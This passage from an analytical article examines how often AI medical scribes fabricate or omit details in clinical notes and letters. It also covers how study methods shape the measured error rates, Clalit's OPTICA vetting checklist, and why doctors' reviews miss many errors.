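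share of notes with a fabrication = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, about 29 per note. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The real share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes and some of the 18 set-ups tested were much worse than others. Still, a vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 98% of its sentences are free of fabrications while a large minority of its notes contain one. Fox and colleagues point out that the study was vendor-affiliated.

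Similar percentages can represent very different results. Anderson and colleagues' 26.3% is lower than Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, but it corresponds to about 16 errors in an average note, so nearly every note must have contained an error under that checklist.

**Omissions.** Reviewers can confirm a fabrication fairly easily by searching the transcript, but they have to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. Anderson and colleagues decided this in advance with their list of expected details, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors they found. Fox and colleagues' models could dismiss an omission if they rated it unimportant or if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and omissions made up only 23.1% of that study's findings.

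The gap largely disappears when the figures use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of their notes, close to the 18% that the Californian doctors reported.

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the reviewer's strictness matters. They compared two sets of verdicts from the same AI model, based on the same evidence, on 1,295 of the possible errors from 115 notes. Their usual strict instruction told the model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason. The other told it to keep a possible error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

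The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. This raised the share of notes with at least one error from 27.8% to 96.5%, even though the notes were the same. Another company's model, also given the strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

For example, the strict review upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient one upheld 88.5%. A misplaced fact is easy to defend because it is still true, but most doctors would move it before signing.

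Neither percentage is the true error rate. The strict standard identifies errors that are hard to dispute, while the lenient one is closer to what a careful doctor would want to fix. The two clinicians who checked the results seem to have preferred a standard closer to the lenient one. They also checked 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and judged all of them to be genuine. The models had rated those 13 as important, so they weren't typical rejections, but they suggest that 31.3% is too low for many practical purposes.

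Other evidence also suggests that the measured error rate depends on how the notes are checked and what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. In another vendor's study, the share of notes with a fabrication fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences. Digital Rights Watch cites a Financial Times report that roughly 90% of AI notes at Stanford's medical school needed manual corrections when doctors examined them closely.

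A good quality score can hide errors in an AI scribe's notes. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes on four simulated visits and rated them poor, good or excellent. All six produced good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors.

**Real and simulated visits.** Actors usually have a clear story to tell, and researchers often record them in quiet rooms. Real visits can be longer and less orderly, which should make them harder for a scribe and raise the measured error rate. But the researchers in California, who studied real visits, relied on each doctor to notice errors, and any that doctors missed would lower the measured rate. Researchers working with simulations could check every word.

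These studies graded visit notes, but Green's error was in a letter. A letter can involve a further round of drafting, so the studies' error rates may not apply to it.

The Californian doctors also used older software, a scribe from mid-2024, while Fox and colleagues tested products from mid-2026. The methods differ enough to hide any improvement between the two dates. To measure a trend, somebody would have to run the same test on successive versions of the same products.

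### Do doctors write more accurate notes?

Doctors also forget details, confuse patients and write down things that nobody said. An error rate for AI scribes can't show whether they have made records worse unless there is a comparable rate for notes written by people.

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the largest comparison so far, led by the US Veterans Health Administration. As NEJM Clinician describes it, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians per case wrote notes from recordings of five simulated family-practice visits. Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks.

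The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. For a visit about heart failure, the human notes averaged 38.4 and the AI notes averaged 32.8, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The AI notes were worse in all ten areas of quality, particularly thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes performed worst with noise and masks.

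This test measured quality and did not count errors, and it may have favoured the humans. A summary on the blog Awesome Capital (2026) notes that the clinicians did not write under real working conditions. A doctor with one recording to summarise can be more careful than one with a full waiting room. Scores of this kind can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the original version of the scale and found almost no correlation between two sets of ratings of the same emergency-department notes.

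For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), Palm, Manikantan and colleagues selected 97 recordings of real visits in five specialties from October 2024. An AI scribe made by Suki, a company where all five authors worked or had worked, wrote one note for each visit, and a specialist doctor wrote another. Two reviewers assessed both notes without knowing which was which. They found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes.

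The 20% is not a reliable estimate of how often doctors normally make things up. The doctors in the study had not conducted the visits, and they worked from the recordings and transcripts to have the same information as the software. Only one doctor wrote the notes for each specialty, so one person's habits could have shifted the result. The reviewers may also have counted reasonable inferences as fabrications. Fox and colleagues similarly argue that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product.

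The difference between 31% and 20% is more informative than either number alone, because the reviewers applied the same standard to both. It suggests that this scribe fabricated more often than doctors given the same task. The result is also more credible because it runs against the company's interest. However, the researchers excluded recordings with very poor sound, which may have helped the scribe.

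The reviewers still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough and better organised, and the doctors' notes more accurate and concise. Reddy and colleagues instead found the doctors' notes more thorough and better organised. The two studies used different products, and Reddy and colleagues included difficult audio, but neither difference clearly explains the disagreement. The Suki result shows how a reader can prefer a note with more fabrications, because the extra detail makes the note seem more careful.

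*Ambient scribe in general practice* compared a scribe's notes with those that family doctors wrote themselves. The scribe's notes were longer in most sections but recorded fewer details about symptoms, even after the doctors had added to them by hand. A doctor writing from memory can record examination findings without having said them aloud. In interviews, the doctors said the scribe often failed to summarise the physical examination properly because they had not described their findings aloud in enough detail.

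None of these comparisons counts errors in the notes that matter most to patients, the ones doctors sign after a real visit. To count those errors, researchers would need recordings of real visits, some with a scribe and some without, and would have to check all the signed notes the same way.

In a March 2025 survey of 1,800 adults in England, 23% said they had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their medical records, Pharmacy Business reports. The survey covered whole records, which can build up over decades, so the figure can't be compared with an error rate per note. Many of those entries must have been written before AI scribes existed.

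## Is it true that every AI tool will make some errors, as Clalit's head of innovation said?

Yes, for any tool a doctor is likely to use, but a patient learns very little from that, because it is true both of an AI scribe that fabricates something in every third letter and of one that does so once in a million letters. The remark is also about tools, whereas Green complained about a finished letter, which a doctor is supposed to check before sending.

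Clalit Health Services is the largest of Israel's four health funds, the non-profit organisations that insure the country's residents and provide most of their care. Ran Balicer, a public health physician, is its deputy director-general and chief innovation officer. He is also a professor at Ben-Gurion University and heads the health side of its AI initiative, according to the university's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here*.

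The summary under the headline of Gefen's Hebrew article quotes Balicer as saying, in translation, "Every tool based on artificial intelligence will err at a certain rate." The Hebrew word translated as "certain" here means "some" or "unspecified", not "sure". The sentence gives no figure and does not mention the urologist's scribe. In the same summary, Ynet adds in its own words that Israeli organisations are already examining similar tools while trying to ensure oversight that would prevent such cases.

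Balicer was blunter at a 2026 conference in New York. Asked about language models' "delusions" (fabrications), he called them a serious problem and, in health care, "a matter of life and death", according to Calcalist's *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it* (2026). In the Ben-Gurion University profile, he says patients and doctors are right to be sceptical because very few AI systems have been rigorously evaluated by accepted medical standards.

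He also warns in that profile against treating AI as a single technology, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on his sentence in Ynet. A program that looks for fractures on X-rays and one that writes letters both make errors at some rate, but the errors are very different. The first has a short list of possible answers, so it can be wrong in only a few ways. The second can produce almost any sentence, including a false statement that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms.

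### Are errors really unavoidable?

The practical evidence for this claim is strong. When researchers and auditors gave several AI scribes the same visits, as described in the previous section, every product made mistakes. But these tests covered only a few dozen products, and someone could still build a better one.

For speech recognition there is a more general argument. Suppose a cough covers part of a patient's answer, and that in recordings that sound exactly like this one, the patient said "no" nine times out of ten. The best the software can do is write "no" every time, and it will be wrong one time in ten. Better software can't fix this, because the missing information isn't in the recording. For a tool that always has to pick an answer:

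lowest possible error rate = 1 − average probability of the most likely wording

Statisticians call the lowest possible error rate the Bayes error rate. If one statement in a hundred is as unclear as the one with the cough, and the rest are perfectly clear, that rate is 0.1% of statements. About 3% of notes with 30 statements would then still contain an error. A better microphone or extra information, such as the patient's medication list, lowers the minimum, but some recordings will always be ambiguous.

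The argument has a gap, however, because a tool does not always have to give an answer. It could write "unclear" and leave the doctor to ask again, which would mean fewer false statements but more blanks. So the developers partly choose how often their scribe writes something false, by setting the level of confidence required before it gives an answer.

The argument also doesn't cover fabrications that begin in the drafting. The model that Asgari and colleagues tested made unsupported statements even when given accurate written transcripts. Nobody has to guess what an accurate transcript says, so the minimum described above doesn't apply to this kind of error. It may still be impossible to remove entirely from models that write by predicting the next word. Naked Capitalism's *AI’s Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate* (2025) is right to present this only as a possibility in its title. Balicer's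 claim about "every" tool is therefore better supported for mishearing than for invention, and the mushroom statement could have been either.

No test could prove Balicer wrong. If a scribe makes an error in a share *p* of its notes, the chance that *n* notes in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3 divided by *n*. A scribe that has produced 300 clean notes could still plausibly make an error in one note out of every hundred. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean notes. Because no realistic test could refute Balicer's claim, it is safe to make and doesn't help anyone choose between two products.

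### What "a certain rate" leaves open

The most obvious missing fact is the rate itself. The measured figures for AI scribes run to around one draft in three with at least one error, which is far more than most people would imagine on hearing that no tool is perfect. Even a much lower rate matters in an organisation the size of Clalit. Balicer told the New York conference that family doctors adopt 200,000 AI-based recommendations every month, such as a prompt to change a diabetes drug after a blood test shows a kidney problem. If one in a thousand of those were wrong, 200 patients a month would be affected. (The one in a thousand is only an illustration, and these are treatment prompts rather than notes.)

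A single error rate also counts a wrong date the same as a wrong drug, and it doesn't show whether anybody notices the error. Clalit has an AI model that searches 25 years of patient records for people who may have hepatitis C without knowing it. Ynetnews' *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026) reports that the model picked out about 500 people, of whom 38 turned out to be carriers. More than nine in ten of those flagged were apparently not infected, but these false alarms do little damage because a blood test settles each one. The model is still very useful, since mass screening of about 50,000 people had found only dozens of carriers.

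A false sentence in a medical letter isn't routinely followed by a blood test that could expose it. It looks like all the other sentences, and the next doctor has little reason to question it. In an introduction to the article on unavoidable errors, Naked Capitalism's editor complains that inaccurate AI notes are still in doctors' language, so only the doctor who saw the patient could catch a mistake. That is too strong, since Green caught the one in her letter, but anyone can understand "psychedelic mushrooms". She could easily have missed the mistake if the letter had replaced one blood thinner with another.

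These factors multiply:

harm from errors = errors made × share that nobody catches × average harm of each

Balicer's remark is about whether AI tools make errors, but the number left in patients' records also depends on how many doctors catch. If an AI scribe makes 300 errors in 1,000 notes and doctors catch 95% of them, 15 remain. If a second scribe makes 50 errors in 1,000 notes and doctors catch half, 25 remain, even though it made one-sixth as many errors. Real figures for the share of errors that doctors catch would be more useful to a hospital than a more precise error rate.

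Clalit's head of innovation also didn't compare the tools' errors with those of doctors, who make mistakes too. Studies so far haven't settled whether signed notes have become more or less accurate since doctors started using AI scribes.

### Is some error acceptable if care improves?

The Jerusalem Post opinion piece *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence* argues that people have learned to live with the flaws of human intelligence and must now learn to live with those of AI. This is a serious point, because a health service that rejected everyone and everything that makes errors would have no doctors or tools. If records written with scribes contained fewer dangerous mistakes than records written without them, a ban would protect patients like Green but harm a larger number of others. Nobody would interview those patients, because they wouldn't know that a scribe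 would have helped them.

Balicer made a similar case for AI at the conference, saying that bureaucracy is the biggest threat to humane medicine and that AI will let doctors look at the patient instead of the screen. In the university's profile, he also says that doctors working with AI have improved patients' outcomes "in hundreds of thousands of cases". The profile cites no study for that number, and the benefits it describes are mainly in diagnosis and prevention, so the claim may not apply to scribes.

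Gefen cites a JAMA Network Open study of scribes used by 263 doctors and other health professionals in six American health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share who reported burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%. Participants also said they could concentrate better on their patients. Gefen points out that the study had no control group and relied heavily on participants' own reports. People who have just received a tool they hoped for may feel better for a month whatever it does. The study did not measure whether patients were better off, though a rested doctor probably gives better care.

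The objection to this reasoning is that the gains and losses go to different people. The doctor saves time, but the patient has a false statement in her file, and it is no comfort to her that the average letter has improved.

Even if some errors are unavoidable, it doesn't follow that this one was. Most of the errors in Anderson and colleagues' test were avoidable, since another scribe got the same detail right. An error in a draft can also be corrected before the letter is sent, and Green herself blamed the missing human check more than the technology.

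Both views are reasonable, mostly because they answer different questions. A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe has to think in averages, since it can't know which patients the errors will affect. Once the clinic has sent out a false statement about a patient, the average is irrelevant. Surgeons accept that a small share of operations will go wrong, but a hospital that had removed a patient's healthy kidney would not respond by quoting the national error rate. Also, the argument from averages justifies accepting errors only if care improves overall, and nobody has yet shown that AI scribes improve it.

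### How Clalit vets its AI products

Clalit's answer to fallible tools is a checklist called OPTICA. Balicer told Ynetnews that Clalit applies it to each AI product it wants to introduce, and that it can run to 77 items. These fall into 13 sections and four domains:

- **Clinical suitability**
- **Data assessment**
- **Development and performance evaluation**
- **Deployment and monitoring planning**

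Five types of stakeholder have to take part, from a clinical expert to the person responsible for the organisation's AI infrastructure. Clalit also requires monitoring after launch because, Balicer says, "the product itself may change". This makes sense for AI scribes, because vendors change the models inside them.

A Clalit scribe would have to go through this process like any other product. Assessing clinical suitability would presumably mean deciding which visits it may record. When reviewing the data, Clalit would want to know how much Hebrew, Arabic and Russian speech the developers had used, since many Israeli visits are in those languages or a mixture of them. The error rates in the previous section came from visits in English, so they can't replace a local test.

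In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, outside researchers Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 sets of guidance for introducing AI in health care and called the OPTICA checklist the most comprehensive. Only OPTICA and a framework from Duke University's health system covered all seven topics they looked for, which ranged from who sits on the responsible committee to what happens after launch. Many hospitals do much less. Hussein and colleagues note that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only about two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

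Still, the review measured how comprehensive each framework is, not whether hospitals that use a longer checklist have fewer accidents. Hussein and colleagues also doubt that every health system could carry out such steps, since most frameworks were written for large, well-staffed institutions. Clalit is one, but a urologist with a private clinic who pays monthly for an AI scribe can't assemble five kinds of specialist to evaluate it.

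The World Health Organization (WHO) has also featured OPTICA, in a 2026 report on how European health systems are putting AI into practice. WHO counts Israel as part of its European region. The report came from a working group of an initiative that Digital Health (2024) described at its launch as joining the region's 53 member states with partners that include companies. The report is almost certainly *Bridging theory and practice*, which WHO's *Data and digital health* page lists under the initiative's first working group.

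Ynetnews' headline overstates the article by calling the checklist a "global healthcare benchmark". According to the article, WHO presented OPTICA as one of four leading approaches in a report about Europe. Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world’s leading approaches* has the same figures and quotation from Balicer, so the two articles probably share a source. Clalit supplied the photographs for the Ynetnews version.

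Neither OPTICA nor the published accounts of the WHO report include results for AI scribes. OPTICA is a set of questions to ask about a product, and the answers for any particular scribe would be in a separate document. The WHO report has eleven case studies. The Israeli ones that Ynetnews describes are the hepatitis C search and a platform from the Israeli company Aidoc that runs several vendors' programs on medical scans. WHO's working group drew lessons from the case studies that would also apply to scribes, such as naming the clinicians responsible and monitoring the system again after every equipment upgrade. But a good process for choosing scan-reading software is only indirect evidence about software that writes letters. Neither news article reports how many products Clalit has rejected because of OPTICA, which would be one sign of how demanding it is in practice.

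### Israeli practice in 2026

The most detailed public plan for an Israeli scribe comes from Assuta Medical Centers, a private hospital network that is developing one with Microsoft. The Jerusalem Post's *Assuta, Microsoft develop AI doctors' assistant to transcribe, document visits* described the project on 5 August 2026, nine days before ABC published Green's story. The system is meant to do more than an ordinary scribe. Before the visit, it will read the patient's record and summarise diagnoses, medicines, recent tests and earlier treatments. During the visit, it will transcribe the conversation and draft a full document, including the doctor's assessment and recommendations. Afterwards, it may help book the next appointment.

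Assuta says that doctors will have to review, correct and approve each document before it enters the record, and that they will remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. According to the article, the developers need to prevent omissions, confusion between patients, and information that did not appear in the original documents. The last two are possible explanations for the mushroom statement. Medical teams are reviewing the system's output and flagging mistakes during training, but the article gives no error rate.

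Assuta hopes to save hundreds of hours of doctors' work a month, which could allow shorter visits and more patients per day. That goal conflicts somewhat with the promise of careful review, because reading a draft closely also takes time. Whether Assuta counts checking time when it calculates the savings will be a strong indication of how seriously it takes the review.

The Israeli government has been more concerned with security. In June 2026 the Health Ministry blocked outside AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on computers connected to government hospital networks. Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*, explains that the ministry was enforcing a directive it had issued in March, at a time of heightened cyber threats. The ministry says it is working on secure ways to allow broader use. The block came before the Green story and had nothing to do with false notes.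 It covers only government hospitals, so it would not apply to Assuta or the hospitals that Clalit owns.

Doctors told Hadar that the block achieves little. One carries a personal laptop around the hospital to run chatbots, although not for diagnosis. Shahar Shelly, who directs the neurology department at Rambam hospital in Haifa, accepts that the block stops attackers from using these tools to get into the hospital's network. But "a network-level block doesn't manage risk. It merely shifts it," he said. A doctor can still upload a patient's details to a chatbot from a phone, and the answer can still be wrong.

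Shelly's objection is convincing on accuracy. If a doctor uses a private phone to turn rough notes into a letter, the hospital has no first draft, no log and no way of knowing that AI was involved. An investigator in a case like Green's would have even less information than her urologist had. The block may still be worthwhile as a defence against hackers, which was the ministry's stated purpose.

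Israel also lacks data on how widely doctors use AI. Ynetnews' *Doctors are using AI, but data is lacking* reports that neither the health funds nor the Health Ministry could supply any at a committee hearing. The ministry was asked to survey doctors anonymously, including on whether they tell their patients they use AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI use by doctors poses risks to patient safety* reports on an earlier letter to Uriel Busso, then health minister, from the head of the medical aid organisation LeMa'anchem. The letter blamed several severe medical errors on staff's unregulated use of chatbots and asked for guidelines with enforcement. Without knowing how many doctors use these tools, nobody can work out the "certain rate" at which the tools make errors in Israel.

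Hospitals are still expanding their use of AI. At a Ynet health conference in November 2026, Avi Tsur of Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, said that AI was very deeply embedded in doctors' work and that his centre had set its own rules for adopting new tools. He said Sheba and other leading hospitals are connecting AI securely to patient records. According to Hadar's Hebrew report of the conference, Israeli hospitals use AI to analyse hundreds of thousands of tests a month. Senior figures at the conference also warned that doctors could become a rubber stamp for AI.

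## Why might a doctor's check miss the error?

A doctor who reads through a draft will notice statements that look wrong, but most of an AI scribe's errors are plausible. To find those, the doctor has to compare the draft with what happened in the visit, which takes time and a reliable source. In studies where researchers knew which errors a text contained, clinicians caught on average between about a quarter and two-thirds of them.

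That is a weak result for the main safeguard, a clinician's signature on every note, which Fox and colleagues observe is the usual reassurance about AI scribes.

### What can the doctor compare the draft with?

The quickest way for a doctor to check the letter is from memory. Memory includes things that no recording contains, such as how a patient's abdomen felt to the touch, but it is unreliable for exact details like a dose or a date.

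A doctor can check the wording in seconds by searching the transcript for "mushrooms". But if the speech recogniser misheard a word, the same mistake will be in both the transcript and the draft, so comparing them will seem to confirm it. Ha and colleagues also found that frequent repeated or missing words made transcripts harder to consult quickly, particularly those from four of the six scribes they tested.

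Audio is the best evidence of what people said, but listening to all of it takes as long as the visit did. In practice, a doctor would replay only a doubtful passage, and only if the recording still exists. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which the scribe's maker deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. That gives the doctor enough time to sign off, but the patient may not see the letter until after the recording has been deleted.

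Checking a draft takes a lot of judgement, even with a good transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same group's test of three scribes, used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same visits. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. No person confirmed each discrepancy, so the count may be too high. Still, a doctor who checked a draft that strictly would have to stop several times per note to decide whether a difference mattered.

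A doctor also has to correct an error everywhere it appears. In the companion paper, about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Green's letter presented mushroom use both as a habit and as a possible cause of bleeding, so a doctor who deleted only the first statement would have left the second.

### Why errors are easy to overlook

Readers often judge a document's accuracy by how well it is written. Typing mistakes and half-finished sentences suggest a hurried writer and prompt a closer look, but AI drafts rarely have them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes language models' output as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's writing. O´Kane and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written letters scored higher than letters written by hand, so a doctor may reasonably feel that an AI-written letter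 is better than usual.

Writing a note also makes a doctor think the case through, which reading someone else's version may not do. *Is There an AI Scribe in Your Future?*, by Halamka and Cerrato, quotes a physician who worries that fluent text makes it easier to skip some of the reasoning that medicine requires. A doctor typing the note would have to think of an explanation for bleeding around a kidney, rather than just accept a plausible one already written.

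A doctor's memory of a visit fades quickly during a full clinic. Taylor and colleagues report that doctors in the Californian pilot began rating their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and at least 21 hours after it for a quarter of the drafts. The doctors may have signed the notes at other times, but within four hours a busy doctor may have seen another ten patients, some with similar complaints. The draft may then be the clearest account available, and the doctor may start to remember the visit the way the draft describes it.

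Trust tends to grow because doctors rarely find out what they missed. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and errors occur independently, a doctor with 20 visits has about a one-in-three chance of a day with no serious errors (0.947²⁰ ≈ 0.34). A day on which the doctor overlooks an error feels the same, so the doctor may come to trust the scribe more after either. Danielle Bitterman, a researcher quoted in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, calls human review essential but not sufficient, and warns that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they rely more on language models. She was discussing AI-drafted messages, but doctors could come to rely on AI-drafted notes in the same way.

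Doctors also have little time to check notes. In the Hawaiian pilot, frequent users' average note grew from 5,741 to 6,121 characters after they started using the scribe. A note of the new length is roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. These doctors spent an average of 5.6 minutes on notes per appointment, including any writing and editing. They could probably skip some familiar text, but they had little time left to compare anything with a transcript.

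An omission is also hard to catch, because no sentence in the draft looks odd. The doctor has to remember the missing fact without a prompt, then notice that it isn't there.

### How much do doctors change, and how much do they catch?

Doctors usually edit AI drafts lightly. Taylor and colleagues obtained the vendor's editing data for 960 notes from the Californian pilot. Doctors changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. In Hawaii, doctors reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

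These figures are a poor measure of how carefully doctors check notes. A doctor may leave a note unedited because it needed no changes or because they didn't read it. Restoring a missing "not" changes one word in a thousand, whereas a doctor who dislikes the scribe's style could rewrite half the note and leave a wrong dose in place. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the share of unedited notes as an early sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. That could reveal that a doctor has stopped reading the notes, but it would miss a doctor who corrects the grammar and overlooks factual errors.

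A better test is to give clinicians a text with known errors and count how many they find. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The physicians had no source document to check the messages against, so this is closer to a test of reading than of proper checking. A doctor who remembers the visit may do better.

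In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI summaries of medical conversations and hospital records, along with the original text. The clinicians highlighted important information missing from the summaries and edited them. Without computer assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences.

The three clinicians worked under favourable conditions. They knew the study was about errors, were co-authors of the paper, and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. Even so, they found only 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. Part of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement about what belonged in the summary, since an AI model had decided which omissions counted. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that a doctor with the transcript open will catch nearly everything.

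People found omissions at roughly the same rate as other errors, both in Biro and colleagues' experiment with physicians and in the *CARE* study. An omission gives the reader no sentence to react to, but this may matter less than it seems, at least when the reader has been asked to look for gaps. A doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic usually hasn't been asked to do that.

Readers catch more errors when the task is easier. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists spotted an average of 61.8% of the missing words that could be detected from the report itself, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. None of these experiments tested doctors signing notes from their own visits, so doctors could catch more or fewer errors in ordinary practice.

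### What review did Green's letter receive?

The published accounts do not establish whether the urologist read the letter before it went out, or whether she had a transcript to compare it with. Whatever her legal duty to check the letter, the false statement alone is not evidence that she failed to do so.

The error makes a careful review seem less likely, because a false mention of psychedelic mushrooms is easier to notice than a wrong date. But the urologist could have read the passage and believed it if she no longer remembered the conversation well. A patient who microdosed would have been unusual but not impossible, and the letter offered a neat explanation for the bleeding.

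How to prevent such an error depends on whether anyone read the letter. If nobody did, the clinic needed a rule against sending unread letters. If the urologist read it and believed it, she needed a source to check it against, and a reminder to read more carefully would have achieved little.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Doctors have good reasons to want AI scribes. In the study of 263 clinicians that Gefen cites, reported burnout fell by about 13 percentage points, though the study had no control group. In the Hawaiian pilot, which had a similar weakness, burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6% of the 79 participants, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

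Scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time. Halamka and Cerrato quote a JAMA study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five American institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall, and they saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

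Halamka and Cerrato do not say what period the 16 minutes covers. It would be 48 seconds per visit over a day of 20 visits, but less than ten seconds per visit over a week of 100.

Other figures also put the time saved at a minute or two per visit at most. Frequent users in Hawaii saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or about 90 seconds per appointment. Harvey and colleagues cite a figure of 15,700 hours saved in a year at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Halamka and Cerrato put Kaiser's use at over 2.5 million visits in 14 months, which would make the saving roughly 25 seconds per visit.

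Doctors tend to feel that AI scribes save them much more time than system logs show. Before the Hawaiian pilot, 32% of participants said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 8% did. The record system's logs showed a fall of just 3.6 minutes a day among frequent users, which was not statistically significant. The two measures cover slightly different groups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe may reduce mental effort more than it saves time, and participants' ratings of mental demand did fall by almost half.

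The logged savings already include whatever checking the doctors did in the record system, but they don't show how much time would be left if doctors checked thoroughly. Clinicians in the *CARE* study, working without assistance, took about 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text. At that speed, reviewing a typical 52-sentence conversation from one of the study's collections would take about seven minutes. A doctor with 20 such visits a day would need almost two and a half hours, far more time than a scribe saved in any of these studies.

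Doctors don't need to compare every note with a recording. They don't do that for notes they write themselves, and a less tired doctor may read more attentively. But a hospital can't count the full time saving and also assume a thorough check, because it measured the saving without that check. Fixing AI mistakes also takes time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and family doctors.

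Randomised trials can supply the missing control group. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025) reports one with three groups of doctors and two scribe products. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial measured doctors' experience over 48,349 visits with a scribe, but collected reports of errors through a survey and did not audit the notes. The survey could include only errors that doctors noticed, so even a trial this large provides little evidence about the errors they missed when signing notes.

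### How often would a serious error get through?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the catch rate. Suppose a doctor has 20 visits a day and uses a scribe for all of them, with serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, the rate that doctors found in the Californian pilot. That is 1.06 drafts a day, or about one. The time between missed errors is then:

working days per missed error = 1 ÷ (visits per day × share of drafts with a serious error × share missed)

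If the doctor catches 90% of these drafts, the daily number that gets through is 20 × 0.053 × 0.10 = 0.106, or about one every nine working days. The catch rates in this table are assumptions, since no study has measured them for notes that doctors sign after their own visits:

| Assumed catch rate | One serious error gets through about every |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.4 working days |
| 50% | 1.9 working days |
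| 90% | 9.4 working days |
| 99% | 94 working days |

The first two rows are close to the results of the experiments with known errors, though those experiments used other kinds of text. Even at 99%, a hospital with 100 such doctors would send out about one seriously wrong note every working day. Many of those notes would do no harm, because the next doctor would ask again or the patient would object.

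The 5.3% rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 3%, the figure in the 90% row would be about 17 working days, and if it were 8%, the figure would be about six. If the doctors who rated the drafts overlooked some serious errors, more would get through than the table indicates.

### Which remedies could help?

Some errors would be easier to catch if each sentence in the draft linked to the transcript passage it came from. A doctor who clicked on the mushroom statement would see either the words attributed to the patient or no supporting passage. This is much faster than searching a whole transcript, and it works well for catching statements that the language model invents.

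Links from the letter's sentences to the transcript don't reveal omitted facts, because there is no sentence to link from. They also don't reveal misheard words, because the transcript contains the same mistake. Linking to a few seconds of audio would fix the second problem, provided the clinic keeps the recording until the doctor signs off. Doctors also have to click the links, and they have little reason to check a sentence they find believable.

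**Flags on doubtful or sensitive statements.** In the other half of the *CARE* reviews, the software highlighted summary sentences that seemed unsupported and source sentences that seemed to be missing from the summary. Clinicians and flags together identified 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians without flags, and the reviews took the same amount of time. With flags, the clinicians themselves identified only 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance.

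The improvement may not have reached the finished text. When an AI model rechecked 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. Clinicians fixed 56% of fabricated sentences with the system and 47% without it, but they edited unflagged fabrications at least as often as flagged ones, so Bedi and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the flags. Each review also had about 25 omission flags, fewer than one in five of which pointed to a real omission, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

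A much narrower flag would suit Green's case better. For example, the software could hold back a letter until the doctor confirmed any statement about illegal drugs. Such statements are rare in urologists' letters, so the prompt would not become routine. The software would check the finished letter, so the flag would work whether the words came from the scribe, dictation or another patient's file. A doctor who no longer remembered the visit well could still confirm a false statement, but would have to consider it separately.

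The same approach works less well for errors in allergies and medicines, because almost every note lists some. Doctors would soon click through the prompts without reading them. A short, routine check of the note's medicines and allergies against the patient's existing list would probably be more useful.

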